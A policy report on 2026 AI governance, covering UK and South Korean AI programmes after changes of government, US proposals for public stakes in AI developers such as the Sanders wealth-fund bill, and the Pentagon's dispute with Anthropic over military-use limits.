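Burnham reorganised AI policy more in his first week than Labour had after winning the election. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Conservatives had created in 2023 and Starmer had kept. He moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) adds that he scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of the science department "a big mistake"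 in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Because these changes came without a general election, an analysis that counts only elections would miss them.

Policy on binding rules changed more slowly. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government might legislate if voluntary testing stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but without government support it had little chance of passing. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government also rejected an emergency power to switch off a dangerous model.

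In October the government instead added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). That would cover much of what the original short bill was meant to do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

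A month later, a House of Commons committee with a Labour majority concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps. For example, the government could not demand access to a model before release, require developers to report incidents, or stop a deployment.

On 30 November, Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and called for international agreement on four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes commentators who attribute his change of priorities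 to a cyberattack on the welfare ministry and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute. Almost two and a half years after the election, incidents and official advice had done more than the election to move the government closer to its manifesto.

### From AI safety to AI security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute, four months before the US also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. He said the UK institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

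The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three weeks after Trump's inauguration and a few days after the UK and the US refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Given this timing, a wish to stay close to the new US administration is a more plausible reason for the new name than British party politics, since Labour had already been in office for seven months and had promised stricter rules.

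The institute's main work continued. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still give it early access to their models, and Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every Western frontier model. The institute's budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But the institute has no legal powers, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop giving it access.

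### The Sovereign AI Unit's small stakes

Labour created one new form of state ownership. It set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 to build up British AI companies (*UK Sovereign AI Unit*, OECD policy database, 2026). The unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, launched a £500 million investment fund in April 2026.

The fund normally invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, on the same terms as private investors. It can also offer fast visas and up to a million processor-hours of free computing. In return for the computing, it often gets a right of first refusal, which lets it invest in the company's next round before others do (Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*). It bought its first shares in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of AI chip work together, and gave computing time to six other companies, according to the UK government's *AI firms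 pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

The fund survived the change of leader and kept investing under Burnham. In November 2026 it invested in the chip designer Fractile and in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training military AI. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) reports that the Budget that autumn added £140 million to the fund.

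The government doesn't publish the size of its stakes, but its usual investment limits imply they are small. Fractile's funding round valued it at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), so £10 million would have bought at most 0.2%. The same sum would have bought about 3% of Agon. By comparison, the state had owned most of Inmos. The fund's entire £640 million would pay for only about an eighth of xAI's Colossus computer.

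The companies the fund has backed are mostly suppliers and specialists. None competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable models, so the fund gives ministers almost no say over those models. But it creates a possible conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Office now houses the AI Security Institute and shares responsibility for the fund with the business department. An official there could have to decide whether to publish bad test results about a company in which the government holds shares.

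### Lee Jae-myung's 30%

Lee began with a much bolder idea about ownership. In March 2025, before the snap election was certain, he suggested that if South Korea produced a company like Nvidia, private investors might hold 70% and the public 30%, so that the country would depend less on taxes. His conservative opponents called the idea socialist. Lee then proposed a national investment fund of at least 50 trillion won ($35 billion) that citizens could join.

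As a candidate, Lee Jae-myung promised 100 trillion won of public and private investment in AI and a free Korean chatbot for everyone. His main conservative opponent, Kim Moon-soo, also promised a public-private AI fund of the same size. Large-scale state support was therefore likely whoever won, and the parties disagreed mainly about whether the public should own shares.

In office, Lee set up the National Growth Fund. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives its size as 100 trillion won, the original plan, but in September 2025 the government raised it to 150 trillion won over five years, half from state-backed bonds and half from private finance. The plan set aside 30 trillion won for AI, more than for any other industry. Most of the fund was for loans, infrastructure and investment through other funds, with only 15 trillion won for buying shares directly. The 30% idea survives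 only as a plan to raise 600 billion won a year from ordinary savers, about 0.4% of the fund's total size, with public money absorbing the first losses.

A party that favours public ownership may still reduce it to attract private investment, as happened with South Korea's National AI Computing Centre. Yoon's government had planned for public bodies to hold 51% of the centre's operating company. Two calls for bids, which closed in May and June 2025, attracted no bidders. Companies disliked the public majority, a clause that could make them buy out the state's shares, and a requirement to use Korean chips. Although Lee's party had talked about public shares, his government cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the other two conditions. A consortium led by Samsung SDS applied that October.

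### The contest to build a national model

South Korea's government doesn't own an AI developer, but it has supported several private ones in a competition. After Yoon's impeachment, the acting government announced a plan in February 2025 to select a team to build a world-class language model. Lee's government turned this into a contest with about 530 billion won of support in chips, data and staff. Fifteen teams applied, and in August 2025 the science ministry picked five, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The aim was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left.

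The first round ended in January 2026. Benchmark tests counted for 40% of the score, expert judges for 35% and users for 25%. LG AI Research came first, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. NC AI was eliminated because of its low score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it because its model used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, including the weights Alibaba had trained. Naver said that such reuse was normal in the industry. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and in February the ministry chose a start-up, Motif Technologies, as the replacement.

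Two of Lee's senior officials came from competing companies. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, had run LG AI Research, and Ha Jung-woo, the president's first AI secretary, had come from Naver Cloud. Naver's exit suggests these connections didn't guarantee protection. LG's win is harder to interpret, though the published tests support it.

The contest made South Korean developers easier for the government to direct, even though it held no shares in them. Teams built their models from scratch, which costs more than adapting a Chinese one, because that was a condition of the support. The government was openly paying firms to align with its goals. But its influence was limited, since Naver could refuse a second chance and continue with its own money.

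### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which Tran calls the AI Framework Act, by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024. Yoon had been suspended from office 12 days earlier, and Lee's party already held a majority. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, more than seven months into Lee's presidency.

It covers two main kinds of risk. Companies whose AI is "high-impact", for instance because it affects medical treatment, hiring or loans, must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as in Biden's revoked order.

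The change of US president didn't settle whether a safety duty lasts longer when it is set by statute, but South Korea provides some evidence that it does. A member of Lee's own party proposed delaying the duties for three years, but the Assembly didn't agree, and the Act came into force on schedule. However, the party that took power had voted for the Act, so this is weaker evidence than it would be if the new government had opposed it.

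The government can also weaken a statute without repealing it. Lee's ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, so even full enforcement would hardly deter a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

### What survived, and why

| Programme | After the change of party | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
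| Edinburgh supercomputer | Cancelled, then revived with up to £750 million | Budget pressure |
| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million kept and £500 million cut, with a larger plan later | Whether the money was already in place |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Kept, renamed, later moved | US politics; a new prime minister |
| Korean computing centre | Kept, with a smaller public share | No bidders |
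| Korean model contest | Kept and developed | Both parties wanted it |
| Korean AI Basic Act | In force on schedule, with fines postponed | Both parties had voted for it |

Opposition from the new party did not permanently end any of the six programmes. The clearest partisan policies were two new promises, and neither was fully carried out. Labour didn't introduce its promised binding rules, and Lee's proposed 30% public share became a small savings fund. Trump, by contrast, kept his party's promise to repeal Biden's order on his first day. Signing a repeal is easier than writing a law or buying a third of an industry, so the difference may have more to do with the type of promise than with the country.

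Geography and trade also limit what a new Korean government can change. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, while the country relies on the US for security. Tran argues that this makes delay and hedging a rational strategy. She treats the growth fund and the AI Basic Act as parts of one national strategy, although they came from different governments. British ministers have more freedom, but they too depend on access to American models.

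These two elections provide little evidence about opportunistic cycles. Yoon's removal forced the Korean election, so no incumbent could have planned policy around it. In the UK, Sunak called the election months earlier than he had to. A prime minister who can choose the date may time the election to suit policy rather than the reverse.

### Public money without safety conditions

Public investment could have given both governments a simple way to make AI safer, since a company that wants free chips will usually accept conditions, but the conditions they chose were mostly not about safety. The UK fund awarded free computing based on companies' strategic relevance, technical quality, growth potential and need. "Trust, Safety & Assurance" is one of the five fields in which Sovereign AI wants to invest, but that means backing companies that sell testing and monitoring rather than requiring every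 company to pass a test. Some of the fund's staff were to come from the AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, so they may well ask about safety in private. In South Korea, the ministry disqualified Naver for using a foreign component, and neither of the two eliminated teams was removed on safety grounds.

Most of the models in South Korea's national programme are probably too small for the strictest duties in the AI Basic Act to matter much. SK Telecom's contest model uses about 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 2% of the Act's threshold, so the strictest duties don't apply to this model.

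The British allowance is similar in size. A million hours on a modern AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second gives at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is modest for a language model, but two of the six companies, Prima Mente and Twig Bio, train models on biology. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for such models, which a company could pass with about 3% of the maximum allowance. Neither company's stated work, on brain disease and industrial microbes, is especially worrying. But if the UK wanted to require a safety test for access to public computing, awards like these would be the place to start, and the government already has an institute that could run the test.

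## Proposals for public ownership of US AI companies

The British and South Korean governments bought small stakes in AI companies, but proposals in the United States in 2026 were much larger. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested 5%, and President Trump has said the government might take stakes. By early December 2026, the US government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American frontier developer.

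### Who would own what

The oldest of these proposals resembles a wartime project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence. He supported this because he doubted that a start-up could keep its secrets from Chinese spies or be trusted with such a powerful weapon. He expected a joint venture between cloud companies, developers and the government, perhaps arranged through defence contracts, rather than a formal takeover. The leading researchers would move to a secure site. This would be soft nationalisation, because officials would take charge of the work while the companies kept their shareholders.

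Haydn Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds allies such as the UK, Japan and the Netherlands. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost. Allies that pay more get more of the technology and get it sooner. Belfield admits that the programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. He expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the others, whose main power would be the threat to leave. The partnership would begin with a pilot model and absorb the remaining projects only if the pilot went well.

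Altman's idea concerns money more than control. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he first raised a government stake with Trump in early 2025. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he wanted leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. Requiring the same of rivals such as Anthropic and Google would protect OpenAI's investors from being the only ones to lose 5%. The reports don't specify the shares' voting rights.

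In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose a complete government takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors conclude that the companies can't make money. The government would run their research like its national laboratories and their computing like a water or electricity utility. Researchers would receive civil service pay, and those who objected could leave. Many probably would, since Google and Meta would still be hiring. Investors had not rejected OpenAI by the autumn, when it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

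| Proposal | Ownership | Who would decide | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project (2024) | Companies stay private | National security officials | Security and a lead over China |
| Allied partnership | Companies stay private | US government, after consultation | Shared costs and a safer lead |
| Bernie Sanders's fund (June 2026) | Public owns 50% of each large company | Seven-member commission | Public control and dividends |
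| Altman's reported offer (July 2026) | Public owns 5% of each leading developer | Not reported | A share of the gains |
| Takeover after failure (August 2026) | State owns OpenAI and Anthropic | Congress and public agencies | AI as a public service |

### The text of the Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026 (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The published text had no bill number yet, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to pass under the Republicans. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

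The US Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each company would pay a tax in new shares, enough to give the government half of every class of stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

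Because the rule applies to every class of shares, it would also weaken founders whose shares carry extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%, while the fund would have 50%. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. That looks unrealistic for Google or Microsoft, whose AI operations share staff, data centres and products with their other businesses.

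A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The president would choose the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the Supreme Court has been weakening these protections since 2020. The bill also doesn't stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so nearly all could leave at once. The fund's votes could then follow a partisan cycle, for example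 by favoring more tests before release under one commission and fewer under the next.

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. Finding the cash would be harder, because the bill does not let payments force a sale of shares. It sets the payment at up to 5% of the fund's value, less running costs, and most of that money would have to come from company dividends. A 5% payment on a 50% stake in OpenAI, worth $700 billion, would be $35 billion a year, but OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

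The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill bans using the fund for bailouts. But the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the annual payment that people had come to rely on could shrink.

### Intel and Trump's other deals

Trump's model for a stake in an AI developer is the Intel deal of August 2025. The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, for a 9.9% stake with no board seat and almost no independent voting power. It did get one way to influence strategy without voting, a five-year right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business. That right makes selling the business more costly to Intel's other shareholders.

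The deal has made a large profit on paper. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026), and Trump said he regretted not asking for more. Malay Mail (2026) reports that he thought the government could sell its shares slowly. The profit is weak evidence that state ownership improves a company, since a passive shareholder gains from a rising share price whatever the cause.

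According to Ma, Trump said in June 2026 that he had spoken to all the AI companies about giving the public "pieces" of them, and that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. A popular payment shortly before the November midterm elections would have fitted an opportunistic electoral cycle, but no payment or agreement followed.

Trump's later remarks were no firmer. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September he told TIME magazine he would not nationalise the leading developers, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company. In November, according to CBS News, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

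The government has found other ways to collect money from AI companies and to monitor them. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China, roughly 15 to 20% according to Mint. OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies have agreed to hire outside auditors for model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement is voluntary, but outsiders could learn more about those companies from the audits than the government learns about Intel from owning its shares.

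### What 5% and 50% of OpenAI would bring

At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion and a 50% stake $700 billion. The table assumes that OpenAI issues new shares to the government for nothing, so the company's total value stays the same and the other owners' shares lose value.

| Stake | New shares per 100 existing | Value | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with ordinary votes | 5.3 | $70 billion | A small vote and no veto |
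| 9.9% on Intel's terms | 11 | $139 billion | Almost none, since the government votes with the board |
| 50% under the Sanders bill | 100 | $700 billion | A veto over mergers and changes to the charter, and up to half the board |
| One golden share on U.S. Steel's terms | Almost none | Nothing | A veto over listed decisions and one director |

The 5% stake is worth about $205 per person when divided among the whole population. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $10 a year from the 5% stake in OpenAI, or about $100 from the 50% stake. Neither payment would replace the income from a lost job, so the case for the smaller stake depends on many companies contributing or on much faster growth.

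A stake of exactly 50% can block a proposal that needs a majority, but it can't pass one without at least one more vote. Managers and directors, rather than shareholders, normally decide when to release a model and how long to test it, so the right to choose directors matters more to a government concerned about safety than the size of its stake. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation holds that right, and at Anthropic a trust set up to protect the company's mission can choose a majority of the board. An ordinary 5% stake would therefore elect no directors at either company. Where such rights belong to a class of shares, the Sanders bill would give the fund half of that class, which could weaken the developers' own safeguards.

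### Purchase, legislation and seizure

Buying shares from willing owners is the simplest legal route, but the president can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided. The Intel deal avoided this problem by using grants that Congress had already funded. Buying all of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion would cost about 157 times as much as the Intel deal. Belfield thinks the price of buying the leading companies makes nationalisation very unlikely. The Government Corporation Control Act also bars agencies from acquiring a company to act as a government agency unless Congress specifically authorises it. A gift of shares, as Altman suggested, would avoid the cost, but Congress would still have to approve paying the proceeds to citizens.

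Congress could also force a transfer of ownership. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market price. The Sanders bill offers no compensation because it calls the transfer a tax. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who considers the transfer plain confiscation regardless of the label.

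Supreme Court precedent offers support to both sides. In *Koontz* (2013), the Court repeated that taxes are not takings, which helps Sanders. In *Horne* (2015), however, it ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop (47% in one year) without compensation, and a tax payable only in shares looks similar. Sanders's lawyers might reply that the growers gave up raisins they already owned, while the companies would issue new shares. But existing shareholders would still lose part of their stake, and a court might well reject the distinction.

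Compensation matters much less if a company is about to fail. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG when it lent the company $85 billion. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing because their stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim. The takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose would therefore be cheap as well as legally easier, though Congress would still have to approve it and then fund laboratories that had been losing billions.

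The Defense Production Act, often mentioned as a shortcut to public ownership, mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers and pay for extra production. A president could use it to demand computing time. The original 1950 act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

The 1952 steel seizure case limits what a president can do alone. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners kept their shares and their managers kept running the mills. The Supreme Court still ruled against Truman 6–3, because no law gave him the power to seize the mills and Congress had considered and rejected granting it in 1947. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

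Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. Seizing an AI developer would probably fall into the uncertain group unless a court held that Congress's 1947 rejection of a seizure power covered it. A president who tried would have a weak case, but the Court took almost two months to stop Truman, which is a long time in AI development. The ruling also doesn't prevent a company from giving up shares under pressure. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign.

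### Whether one national project would be safer

The safety case for merging developers is that it could reduce racing and improve security. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk. A domestic merger would still leave foreign rivals in the race, however. On security, Belfield uses the RAND Corporation's five-level scale and says that no company had reached the third level when he wrote. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth are meant to stop foreign governments.

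To reach those security levels, staff might have to accept background checks on their finances and families, leave their phones outside, and work in windowless rooms. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive people away, so no company is likely to adopt these measures unless its competitors must too. This is a good argument for government involvement but a weaker one for ownership, because a law could impose the same standards on private companies.

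He also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, and adding them up treats every quality as equally important. The private and national projects tie at 16 points, while the allied one gets 10 (lower is better). Belfield wants governments to play a much larger part in AI, yet his ranking gives a purely national project no overall advantage over the companies. The allied project's better score depends on allies having real influence. If the US government makes the decisions anyway, as he expects, the allied project could behave much like the national one.

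The main danger of a single national project is that a few people would control it and outsiders could not see what they were doing. Manhattan Project officials hid its funding from Congress and even from the vice-president. Today a researcher who thinks OpenAI is careless can join a competitor or talk to the press, and a government institute can test models that the government doesn't own. A classified national project would remove the competitor, make talking to the press a crime, and leave the institute testing the government's own models. Private developers can also resist the government. Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands and went to court over the consequences, which a state-owned developer could hardly have done.

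Partial ownership creates a different problem because the government would profit from companies it is supposed to restrain. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, giving the government a reason to help it grow. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $140 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $70 billion.

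This conflict is easy to exaggerate when the stake is small. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it benefits from profitable AI companies even if it owns no shares. A 5% stake would raise its claim on each extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60. But unlike corporation tax, which treats all companies alike, shares give the government a reason to favour particular companies. Share prices also fall as soon as a regulator announces a delay, so the loss is much more visible than a drop in future tax receipts.

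In principle, a fund that owned half of every developer could weaken the race dynamic without merging the companies. It would profit equally from OpenAI's success and Anthropic's, so it would have little reason to let either cut precautions to beat the other. In the race model's terms, common ownership would reduce enmity, at least on the fund's part. The fund could instruct its directors at every company to vote for the same six-month testing period.

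The Sanders bill seems to rule out using the commission's votes to arrange a joint delay among AI developers. It bars the commission from voting in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, even as a side effect. That is a sensible rule against price-fixing, but a joint delay also affects competition, so the companies' other shareholders could challenge it in court. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Under his bill, the commission could press each developer separately to slow down, but each could object that its rivals might not. An exception for joint safety measures would fix this and improve safety more than most of the bill's other provisions.

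The proposed takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands. Schneier and Sanders want the new public laboratories to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and to limit training runs to what benefits the public. If the laboratories did so, two of the leading developers would leave the race to build it and the rest would continue. Whether that made the race safer would depend largely on how careful the remaining companies were.

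### The case against public ownership

The strongest American opposition comes from the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, which favour limited government. Both argue that a government owning shares will reward friendly companies and protect established ones. Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, when a government could easily have bet on the wrong company. This is a good objection to individual deals like Intel's, but a weaker one to Sanders's fund or Altman's. Those funds would take the same percentage from every company covered, so officials would not have to pick a winner.

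The R Street Institute also warns of capture, in which officials come to identify with the companies they oversee. Its main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected American airlines from competition until Congress abolished it. But those airlines were privately owned, so the example shows that close regulation can lead to capture even when the government owns no shares. It therefore counts equally against some alternatives to public ownership.

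U.S. Steel is a better example for the critics. The R Street Institute reports that the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This is the clearest American case of a government using a share to overrule a company's plans, and it saved jobs rather than making anything safer. With similar rights over an AI developer, a president could demand more testing, or could stop it from closing a data centre in a state the president needed to win.

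The objection most specific to AI concerns free speech. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, fears a government AI that could rewrite history and watch citizens, according to Ma. Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether ownership would let officials shape chatbots' answers or see what people type into them. Shareholders don't normally get customers' data, and a 5% stake without a board seat would give officials little new power, but directors who answer to a public commission could ask for much more. The Sanders bill does not address control over what models say. A clause protecting speech and user data would answer much of this objection.

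Critics also say that the Sanders bill would push companies abroad, according to The Center Square. The bill tries to prevent this by treating a foreign company that takes over a covered company as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders keep more than half of it. That rule can't stop founders from starting their next company in London or Singapore, and investors would still take into account the fund's automatic share of each new issue. If OpenAI, worth $1.4 trillion and half owned by the fund, sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. The fund would gain $5 billion and the existing private owners would lose $5 billion, with a similar loss each time the company raised money this way.

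Supporters can reply that state ownership has not scared investors away from Intel, whose shares rose about fivefold in the ten months after the deal. Mike Dolan makes this point in a Reuters column, though he adds that nobody knows how a government shareholder would use its influence. The Intel deal was easier for investors to accept because the government provided money and promised to stay passive, whereas Sanders's fund would provide no money and would take an active role.

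The R Street Institute prefers general regulation and taxes that apply to everyone. A higher tax on profits could raise a similar amount of money for the public without putting officials on company boards, but it would not give the public a vote, which for Sanders is half the purpose. Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that when Altman met Sanders in June, he supported the principle of public ownership but not the 50% stake that would carry real power.

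Huddleston and DeHaven argue that Trump's purchases have made Sanders's plan easier to defend, because once the government owns companies, the remaining dispute is over who uses that power and for what. Any shares Trump acquires and doesn't sell will pass to the next president in January 2029. Unless a contract or statute limits how the government can vote them, the new administration could use them for the opposite purpose on its first day.

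## US government control of private AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's models from military work, made the company block access to its most capable models, and asked OpenAI to limit a release. These events show that a government can direct AI companies without owning them.

### The prediction of soft nationalisation

Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in 2024 that US officials would add controls over AI developers one at a time as national security worries grew, and would take companies over only as a last resort. A full takeover seemed unlikely because the industry had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, and because companies such as Google and Microsoft had built their long-term plans around AI. The group called this gradual process soft nationalisation and listed 13 sets of policy tools, each ranging from mild to severe. Five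 of the sets give an idea of the range:

| Area | Mild tool | Severe tool |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key figures | Permanent officials inside each developer |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or choice of executives |
| Training | Reports on large training runs | A ban above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government as the only distributor |
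| Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | A ban on specific uses |

With all the tools for controlling how a model is used, officials restrict what customers can do with it. But in the largest dispute of 2026, the government wanted to remove restrictions that the company wanted to keep.

### Two limits in a military contract

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody at the Pentagon had called the company a security risk.

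Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once it was running on military systems.

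In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons, and that surveillance law didn't account for how much AI can work out about people. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

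Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either use Anthropic wanted to rule out: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or autonomous weapons without human involvement. If he was right, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could set any limits on the military.

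### The ultimatum and the bans

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, thought the second threat undermined the first, because a company could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

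Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it up to six months to stop. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

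Hegseth's order was the most dangerous of these measures for Anthropic because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing, both work for the military. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

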